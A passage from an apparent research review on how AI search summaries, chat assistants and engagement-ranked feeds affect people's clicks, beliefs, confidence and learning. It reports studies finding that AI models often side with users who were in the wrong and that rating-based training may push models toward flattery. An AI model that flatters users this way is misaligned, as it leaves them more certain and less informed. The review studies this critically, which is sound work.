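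The other criticism is stronger. Pew did not see the pages its participants saw in March. It reran their searches in April and assumed that the results matched. Google's summaries change from week to week and even from one browser to another, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. If these errors were random, they would have made the two groups look more alike, and the true difference would be larger than Pew reported. The method may also explain why Pew's click rates are so low. If a link had dropped off the first page by April, Pew would have recorded a person who clicked it in March as leaving for an unrelated site.

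A "skewed queryset" could also refer to how searches with summaries differ from searches without them. Only 8% of one- and two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of searches beginning with a question word. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and stop there whether or not Google shows a summary.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same records to account for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Their model controlled for search length, whether the search was a question, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary was present. The link between summaries and ending the session was much weaker for questions than for other searches, which suggests that people who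 ask questions often stop after one page whether or not they see a summary. The researchers, who work at Pew, state that observational data can't show that the summaries caused these differences.

In the later experiment, participants who saw Google as usual made 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview than on searches without one (0.38 against 0.63 per search). Pew made the same kind of comparison. The experiment's estimate of the overview's own effect was nearly the same, a 38% reduction, so in that sample at least, differences between the two kinds of search added little distortion. Google's claim about total traffic could also be true if people now search more often for other reasons.

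### An AI answer on a newspaper's own site

*The Washington Post* tested AI answers on readers who searched its archive in October and November 2024. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the results for 37,561 readers. One group got the usual ranked list of articles, and the other got the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

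Readers with the AI answer opened 18% fewer articles per search, a drop also seen on Google. But they searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). A company that looked only at clicks per search would have mistaken this small gain for a loss. Readers with the AI answer were less likely to open an ordinary result or go back to browsing the site, and more likely to open a cited article or search again.

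The amount of searching didn't detectably change on Google, perhaps because people already use it for almost everything they look up. A newspaper's readers, by contrast, mostly browse, so a better search page can draw them away from the home page. Lee and colleagues add that extra searches on a service like Google's might not lead to any publisher.

The researchers also measured the range of topics readers covered. Counting both the answers displayed and the articles opened, readers covered the equivalent of 5.55 topics with the AI and 4.58 without it, and the mix shifted towards less popular subjects. But people may not have read all the answers displayed, and when the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers did not cover a significantly wider range of topics with the AI. The researchers also assigned topics to each answer based on the articles it cited, so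 the measure doesn't capture what the answer left out. All the material came from one newspaper, so covering more topics didn't necessarily mean consulting more sources.

Lee and colleagues point out that an AI answer changes the meaning of a click. People may click to check the answer, get more detail or fill a gap. Those who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

Suppose the homeowner asks Google whether to take the 30-year loan, and the overview mentions that a longer term can cost more overall. The homeowner then works out the extra $12,600 in a spreadsheet and turns the offer down. Agarwal and Sen's software would record this as a zero-click search. If clicks were used to measure independent thinking, the homeowner would score lower than a neighbour who clicked on a lender's sales page and believed what it said.

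Clicks are still useful evidence about the range of sources people consult, one of the four measures of independent thinking. People visit other sites less often when the page has an overview, so they have fewer chances to check the overview. Clicks don't measure whether they would have used those chances.

### How X weighs a reply

Researchers can see the first link, from objective to screen, more clearly in feeds because the objective is partly public. In 2023 Twitter (renamed X that July) published the weights its ranking formula gave to predicted reactions. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter soon replaced these weights, keeping the values for likes and retweets but cutting a reply to 13.5,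 according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

A hypothetical post with a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.165 under the first weights. Replies supply four-fifths of that score, although a like is eight times as likely as a reply. Under the second weights, replies still supply about 70%. A post that makes a few people angry enough to reply can therefore outscore one that many people enjoy without replying.

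In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the release of the formula "a big deal" but explained why it reveals less than it seems to. Platforms change their weights often, so a published list goes out of date. The predictions come from models trained on private data, which Twitter couldn't release. And a post's reach depends on the feedback loop between users and the software, so doubling a score doesn't double the audience.

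X (2026) says its newer system has no hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, and that a model instead infers this from each user's past reactions. The model also predicts the chance that a user will dwell on a post. Narayanan had warned that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes things people can't help staring at but would never share. X gives the formula but not the values of the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a reply counts now.

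### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a feed ranked by engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order, for its author's emotions, their own emotions, its political content and whether they wanted to see more tweets like it.

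Each person was thus compared with themselves, at the same moment and with the same list of followed accounts. The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
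| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows show how well engagement works as a proxy for what people want. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked, so engagement was a fair guide in general, but it was a bad guide for politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so revealed preferences can differ from stated ones, much as in the two-selves model.

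Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that the person had rated most worth seeing. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level.

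Using hostility as a tie-breaker between tweets that readers wanted equally fixed much of this without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. The exercise drew on only twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its tweets. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare in the sample for anyone to choose them. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

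Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same feeds by account instead of by tweet. Among 376 participants, matched to give equal numbers on the left and right, Elon Musk's account appeared in 179 of the engagement feeds and 94 of the chronological ones. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility from the ranking, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. Engagement ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts. It also made the feeds of left- and right-leaning users more alike, because people's own choices of whom to follow were more partisan than the ranking's selections.

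### Values and replies on X

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used people's general values instead of ratings of single posts. They surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected two feeds from each in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts a user followed tended to reflect that user's values. Among the posts the algorithm amplified, the correlation was negative, so posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach them.

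The researchers traced this to replies. People mostly agreed with the posts they liked and reposted, but they often replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm seems to have learned disproportionately from them, which fits the large weights on replies in the 2023 formula. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein declined to guess whether that was because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue more.

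The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations for what the ranking favoured. Some support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who told 404 Media's readers in a post on X that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that the company knew it. He said X had since raised the weight on replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. If he is right, changing one weight altered what millions of people saw, which is an example of the first link in a commercial product.

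Ranking by stated values is technically possible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight each value should carry. In two controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from the engagement feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that he worried about "value echo chambers", where everything a person sees agrees with them. The stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues built gives some support to that worry.

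### Switching the algorithm on and off

The audits compare people's feeds at one moment. To test whether a feed changes people, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure the effects over time. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content these users saw changed a great deal and they spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

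In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) explain that result by suggesting that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off.

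Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following afterward.

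This matters for interpreting Milli's audit, because a "chronological" feed already contains accounts that an algorithm recommended. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people, and most of the results are only moderately certain. But they show that the second link can work through a lasting action, following someone, as well as through a passing reaction.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation. A 2025 experiment in *Science*, which Gauthier and colleagues summarise, did find an effect when a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. The two results are compatible because swapping a whole ranking rule changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, while the extension moved only the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party. The *Science*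 experiment is better evidence of the effects of hostile posts, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is better evidence of the effects of X's actual algorithm in 2023.

None of these outcomes measures reasoning. Someone who became more critical of the Trump investigations after moving to the algorithmic feed may have absorbed slogans or weighed unfamiliar arguments, and would give the same survey answers either way. Anger doesn't measure reasoning either. A person who writes a furious reply to a politician may have read the post more closely than anyone who liked it, and the calmest feed in Milli's study had the fewest opposing voices. To connect a feed to the quality of thinking, researchers would have to give users of each version a problem with a checkable answer, such as whether a post's conclusion follows from the figures it cites.

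## Experiments on thinking while the tool is in use

Laboratory researchers choose both the task and the tool, so they can give people a problem with a checkable answer. They can also deliberately make the tool give wrong answers, which a company is unlikely to do to its customers. But the experiments are less realistic than everyday use, because most participants spend less than an hour on a task they didn't choose, usually for a fixed fee.

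### Remembering what a computer will keep

The early worry about search engines concerned memory. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Some participants believed the computer would save their typing, and others that it would erase everything. Those who expected to lose the statements recalled more of them afterwards. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than they remembered the statement itself. The researchers compared this to relying on a knowledgeable colleague, where it is enough to remember whom to ask.

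Papers on AI such as *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) still cite this work, but its replication record is mixed. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. One of them, from the 2011 paper, had found that people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard trivia questions. Camerer and colleagues found no such effect, but they did not repeat the paper's typing task. Schooler and Storm returned to that task in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they thought the saving was reliable.

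That condition makes the memory effect look like sensible offloading, since people have little reason to memorise something that will still be available later. The typing task also involved no searching, so it is better evidence about saved files than about Google.

### Narrow questions, narrow results

A search engine that ranks pages by relevance gives people more of whatever they asked about. If the homeowner types "lower my monthly payment", it favors pages about lowering the payment, and the extra $12,600 may not come up. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this combination of narrow queries and relevance ranking in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

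In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term for learning more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned one way, and between 9% and 34% did, depending on the topic. The lean correlated only weakly with the person's existing belief, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, among another 713 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had been looking for confirmation.

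Next, the researchers tested how much search results could change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and as much as 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up, 251 people saw identical balanced results under different search terms, and their beliefs didn't differ, which ruled out the phrase itself as the cause.

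Answers from ChatGPT had a similar effect. A further 774 people read its reply to one of two opposed queries, and the two groups' beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Queries also affected behaviour in a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, where 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

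These differences are large because the researchers assigned the slanted phrases. When people chose their own, most wrote neutral ones. A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. All of them rated caffeine and wrote their own search term. Half then ran their own search, while the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People whose beliefs differed by one point beforehand differed by an average of 0.64 points afterwards if they used their own terms, and 0.55 if they used the balanced one. The slant of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so people mostly kept their opinions for other reasons.

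Leung and Urminsky also tried several remedies. Letting people choose and run a second search didn't weaken the link between their old and new beliefs, though only 130 people took part in that test. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

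Changing the software changed people's views without any effort on their part. In one experiment, 770 people used a custom search engine to look up how thinking abilities change with age. Those shown a mixture of favourable and unfavourable pages ended up with a less gloomy view than those shown results for the search term they had entered (3.88 against 3.28). In a similar experiment with 793 people, a chatbot told to give several perspectives produced nearly the same shift compared with one told to give the most relevant answer. The studies don't show that the less gloomy view was more accurate.

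Participants rated the broader results as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones. So a search company could widen its results without annoying users, at least on topics like these. But a company that chose between the two versions by such ratings would have no reason to prefer the broader one.

### An answer in place of links

People who use a chat assistant don't have to choose among pages. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared people who used a language model with people who used web search to prepare advice on gardening. The language model group spent less time on the task, reported learning in less depth and wrote sparser advice, as summarized in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The gardening task was one of seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. The pattern held even when the model's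 summary and the web links contained the same core facts, so the cause was probably the format. People who read a summary don't have to decide what matters and fit it together, as people who read several pages do.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another experiment with a similar result. Participants who did their research with ChatGPT reported less mental load than those who used a search engine, but the search-engine users appeared to go into the material in more depth.

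Part of the effort of web search goes into closing pop-ups and discarding irrelevant pages, so a lighter load is not in itself a loss. Zhi and colleagues also point out that Melumad and Yun relied on people's own ratings of how much they had learned, and that gardening advice rarely requires weighing conflicting sources. People who felt they had learned less could still know enough to garden.

### Following a wrong answer

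In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave used an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people in a laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult a chat assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

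The 79.8% covers only puzzles on which people opened the chat. They consulted the assistant and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it would have erred (0.528 × 0.798). Many would also have made the same mistake without help, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Comparing accuracy with and without a bad assistant is therefore a better way to measure its effect. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved, whether or not they opened the chat.

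| Condition | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a wrong assistant lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points and a right one raised them by 25. At those rates, having the assistant improves scores on average if it is right more than 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ 39.5), provided that people's habits don't change with its accuracy. Current assistants are right far more often than that on short puzzles, so someone who always copied them would score better. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. But when the assistant is wrong, people are less likely to catch the mistake than if they had never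 asked.

People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

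Shaw and Nave see this as cognitive surrender, but the final answer alone can't show how much thought preceded it. Someone who worked through the puzzle and was persuaded by the assistant's false explanation would give the same final answer as someone who pasted it in. Differences between participants give some support to Shaw and Nave's interpretation. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and about a quarter as high for each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability on a short test.

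### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the deadline reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the assistant was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. But on puzzles where people consulted the assistant, they followed its wrong answers about as often with a deadline (72%) as without one (75%), so having more time does not seem to have made them more careful.

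In the third experiment, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. With the payments and feedback, people who consulted the assistant rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% without them. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

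Even so, they followed 58% of the wrong answers. The last two rows of the table also show that the bonus and feedback helped people at least as much when they worked alone. Compared with having no AI, a wrong assistant lowered scores by 12 points for unpaid participants and 19 points for paid ones. The gap could be chance, since each participant did only one puzzle without AI. Still, there is no sign in these figures that motivated people escape the harm, and because they do better alone, they have more to lose by deferring.

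The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Outside the laboratory, people often have one without the other. The homeowner has thousands of dollars at stake in the choice of loan, a much stronger incentive than 20 cents, but nobody will tell them a minute later whether the assistant was right, and they may not find out for years, if ever.

### Asking before or after one's own attempt

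The puzzles have one right answer and take a minute or two. Zhi and colleagues, at the universities of Chicago and Toronto, chose a slower task closer to civic life. Their 393 participants played members of a city council deciding whether to accept a company's plan to deal with water it had polluted, in return for dropping lawsuits against it. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaigners' pamphlet and a birthday interview with the company's founder. Each participant wrote an essay defending a decision. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

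The researchers randomly assigned participants a time limit of 10 or 30 minutes and access to a GPT-4o chatbot, loaded with the documents, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

| Average score | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
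| Recall of the documents (out of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who started with AI wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, while people who started alone did best when they had 30. There is strong statistical evidence that the effect of when people got AI depended on how long they had to write, but the individual comparisons are weaker than the averages suggest. With 10 minutes, the groups that started with AI did significantly better than the group that got it last, but not significantly better than the group that never had it. The late group had only about three minutes with the chatbot, and 38% of its members often couldn't make good use of it. With 30 minutes, the gap in essay scores was about one point, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, and no two groups differed significantly.

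The evidence of harm is firmer for memory. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had AI throughout recalled significantly less of the documents than those who had no AI, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of only 34% of the documents, against 44% for those without AI. But they answered factual questions about the documents just as well, so they had not simply ignored the material.

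How people used the extra time may explain the reversal. Zhi and colleagues compared the 30-minute essays with the 10-minute ones and found that people who had started alone had added about two arguments that weren't in the chatbot's replies, while people who had started with AI had added almost none. The early-access group had 20 minutes without the chatbot, the same as the late-access group, but gained little from them. Once people had a ready-made list of arguments, they seem to have stopped looking for others. People with access throughout didn't even use all the arguments they were given, since the chatbot's replies to them contained 6.7 valid arguments on average and their essays contained 4.4.

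With 30 minutes, the late-access group's essays contained as many arguments as those of people without AI, but were significantly less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the company's plan added, on average, about two points in its favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The homeowner could similarly work out the break-even point first and then ask the assistant what they had missed.

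The groups with and without AI rated their own critical thinking almost the same. If people can't tell when a tool has affected their reasoning, self-ratings like those in the gardening experiment may miss an effect or give a wrong estimate of its size.

### Agreement and certainty

An assistant's advice about a quarrel with a flatmate is harder to check than its answer to a puzzle. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side in personal conflicts. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

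The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right.

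Those who received agreement rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined dilemmas and 1.04 points higher in their own conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In letters participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who hadn't.

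These figures compare an AI that agreed with users to one that condemned their actions. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the comparison AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the earlier version of the paper). None of the experiments had a neutral group, so they can't show how much of the gap came from agreement raising people's certainty and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took neutrality for approval. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict at least gives a standard for which group judged better, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the people the critical AI persuaded to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

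A warm, chatty style had no more influence on people's judgements than a machine-like one. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who believed a human had, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

### From good ratings to worse judgement

Participants preferred the AI that had made them more certain. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They described the agreeing AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so they probably didn't notice that they trusted it more because it agreed with them.

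If agreeable replies earn better ratings, approval-based training will make a model more agreeable, as OpenAI suspects happened in the GPT-4o update, and the model will then give users less to reason with. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who hears only their own side repeated loses the main benefit of asking for advice and also becomes more confident. If that user then decides not to apologize, ratings, return visits and A/B tests based on them would not record it.

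In these experiments, the same people rated agreement higher and became more certain after receiving it. Nobody trained a model on their ratings, so it is an inference that such training would make a model more agreeable. The strength of that pressure also depends on the alternative to agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who discussed choices such as investments, did not prefer the more flattering AI. Cheng's participants chose between approval and a rebuke about their personal conduct. People may well prefer flattery to a rebuke but not to tactful, candid advice, and a model trained on ratings of all three might not drift nearly as far toward flattery.

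Certainty about a quarrel is also only loosely related to reasoning, since someone could reflect for an hour and still conclude that they had been right. But the agreeable assistant changed people's judgement by affirming what they had done, and in the puzzle experiments confidence also rose, without a matching rise in accuracy. In both cases, people lost doubt that might have led them to check their conclusions.

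### Brain recordings during essay writing

An experiment at the MIT Media Lab tried to observe reduced thinking directly. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tool. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate *connectivity*, or how closely the signals at different places vary together. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity and felt the least ownership of their essays. They were also worse at recalling what they had written, according to the summary in *PAUSE*.

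Eighteen of the participants returned for a last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues described this as *cognitive debt*. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to software, where programmers have used "debt" since 1992 for the extra work later that results from releasing immature code to save time now.

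The recordings from the earlier sessions are good evidence that using ChatGPT saves mental effort. Writing an essay takes planning, memory and attention, and people who leave much of that to ChatGPT have less to do. The poorer recall fits the results of Zhi and colleagues. But the recordings measure only effort during the task, so they can't show a debt. A person adding up bills on a calculator would presumably show less activity than one doing the sums by hand, but that wouldn't be evidence that the calculator had damaged their arithmetic. Lower activity can even come with skill, since a practised task often takes less effort than a new one.

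Only the last session bears on lasting effects, and it included just 18 people, some switching from ChatGPT to unaided writing and the others switching the opposite way. Those who returned may also have differed from the 36 who didn't. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, but they were compared with people who had already done so three times. Their weaker engagement could therefore reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the results allow a more conservative interpretation.

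## Experiments that take the tool away

The former ChatGPT users in the MIT Media Lab's essay experiment wrote without the tool only once, and there were too few of them to show whether using it had changed their ability. Other researchers have run larger trials in which one group practises with an AI, a comparison group practises without it, and both then take the same test unaided. These trials give the most direct evidence on the third link, between what people do with a tool and what they can do later.

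### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people. They revised the paper in October 2026, so press reports on the original April version give older figures.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems online. One group could ask an assistant for help on the first 12, while the other worked alone. Neither group had the assistant for the last three problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

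Uneven dropout could explain part of that gap. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions may well quit if given 15 problems to do alone, but with an assistant the same adult can finish by copying its answers. The control group then loses its weakest members before the test while the AI group keeps them, so the groups differ despite random assignment. Participants took no test beforehand, so the researchers had no measure of starting ability to correct for this.

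The second experiment, with 667 people, therefore began with three easy problems that everyone did alone. A smaller concern was that losing a panel from the screen could itself be distracting, so this time the control group also had a panel, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared at the same time as the assistant. The gap in the final test shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%.

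Dropout could still have differed between the groups, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only people who had solved all three easy problems. This removed more than half the sample, and slightly more of the AI group (59%) than of the control group (54%), as expected if weaker participants were more likely to stay when they had help. The gap was still 7 points among the remaining people, who could clearly do basic fractions. However, the result isn't far from the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.03), and the paper's counts for this subgroup are off by a few people.

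The third experiment tested reading comprehension, where participants couldn't just copy a calculation. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without an assistant based on GPT-5, then three more alone. Excluding people who failed an attention check or an initial question left 85 in the AI group and 83 in the control group. To be cautious, the researchers also tried dropping the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

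| Share of final problems solved | AI earlier | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment, only people who solved all three easy problems | 78% | 85% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |
| Reading, without the two lowest AI scorers | 78% | 89% |

The effect has the same direction every time, but its size is less certain. On a test of three problems, a gap of 6 points means the average AI user solved about 0.2 fewer problems.

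The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped more problems, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. In the reading experiment the difference was significant, at 8% of problems against 1%, but that amounts to about 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

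### Who asked for answers

In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They did worse on the final problems than both the users who had asked for hints and the control group. Their skip rate rose by 11 points between the initial and final problems, compared with 6 points in the control group and 4 among those who asked for hints.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that getting answers is harmful and getting hints is safe. Someone who wanted to collect the fee and leave would ask for answers, and would also skip problems later. The control group must have contained such people too, but nobody can identify them, so the comparison is between the least patient AI users and a control group of both patient and impatient people.

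Liu and colleagues point out that the people who asked for answers also scored worse at the end than they had at the beginning. This rules out the explanation that they were simply weaker from the start. But the final problems were harder, so the drop doesn't show that they lost any ability. Each initial problem took a single operation, while two of the three final ones took several. The control group also skipped more problems at the end than at the beginning.

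*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that comes a little closer to identifying the cause. People solved logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated assistant available in the middle one. They asked for help more when asking was easier, which fits the remedy in the delegation equations of making each request take slightly more effort. Those who asked for help did worse after the assistant was gone, though they too had chosen whether to ask. In a statistical model of participants' ability, later skill was linked more to how much reasoning they kept doing themselves than to how often they asked.

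To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get either hints or answers. A trial in Turkey came close to this.

### Mathematics lessons in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in autumn 2023. The paper first circulated as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and appeared in a scientific journal in 2025. Unlike the online experiments, this one had real stakes, because students' practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

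Each of the four 90-minute sessions had three parts. A teacher reviewed a topic on the board, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem matched a similar one from the practice. Only the practice differed between classes, which the researchers assigned at random to one of three conditions:

- Students in the control classes used their textbook and notes.
- Students with *GPT Base* also had a chat window like ChatGPT's, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.
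- Students with *GPT Tutor* had the same window, but with hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected students to make.

The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the control classes' average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

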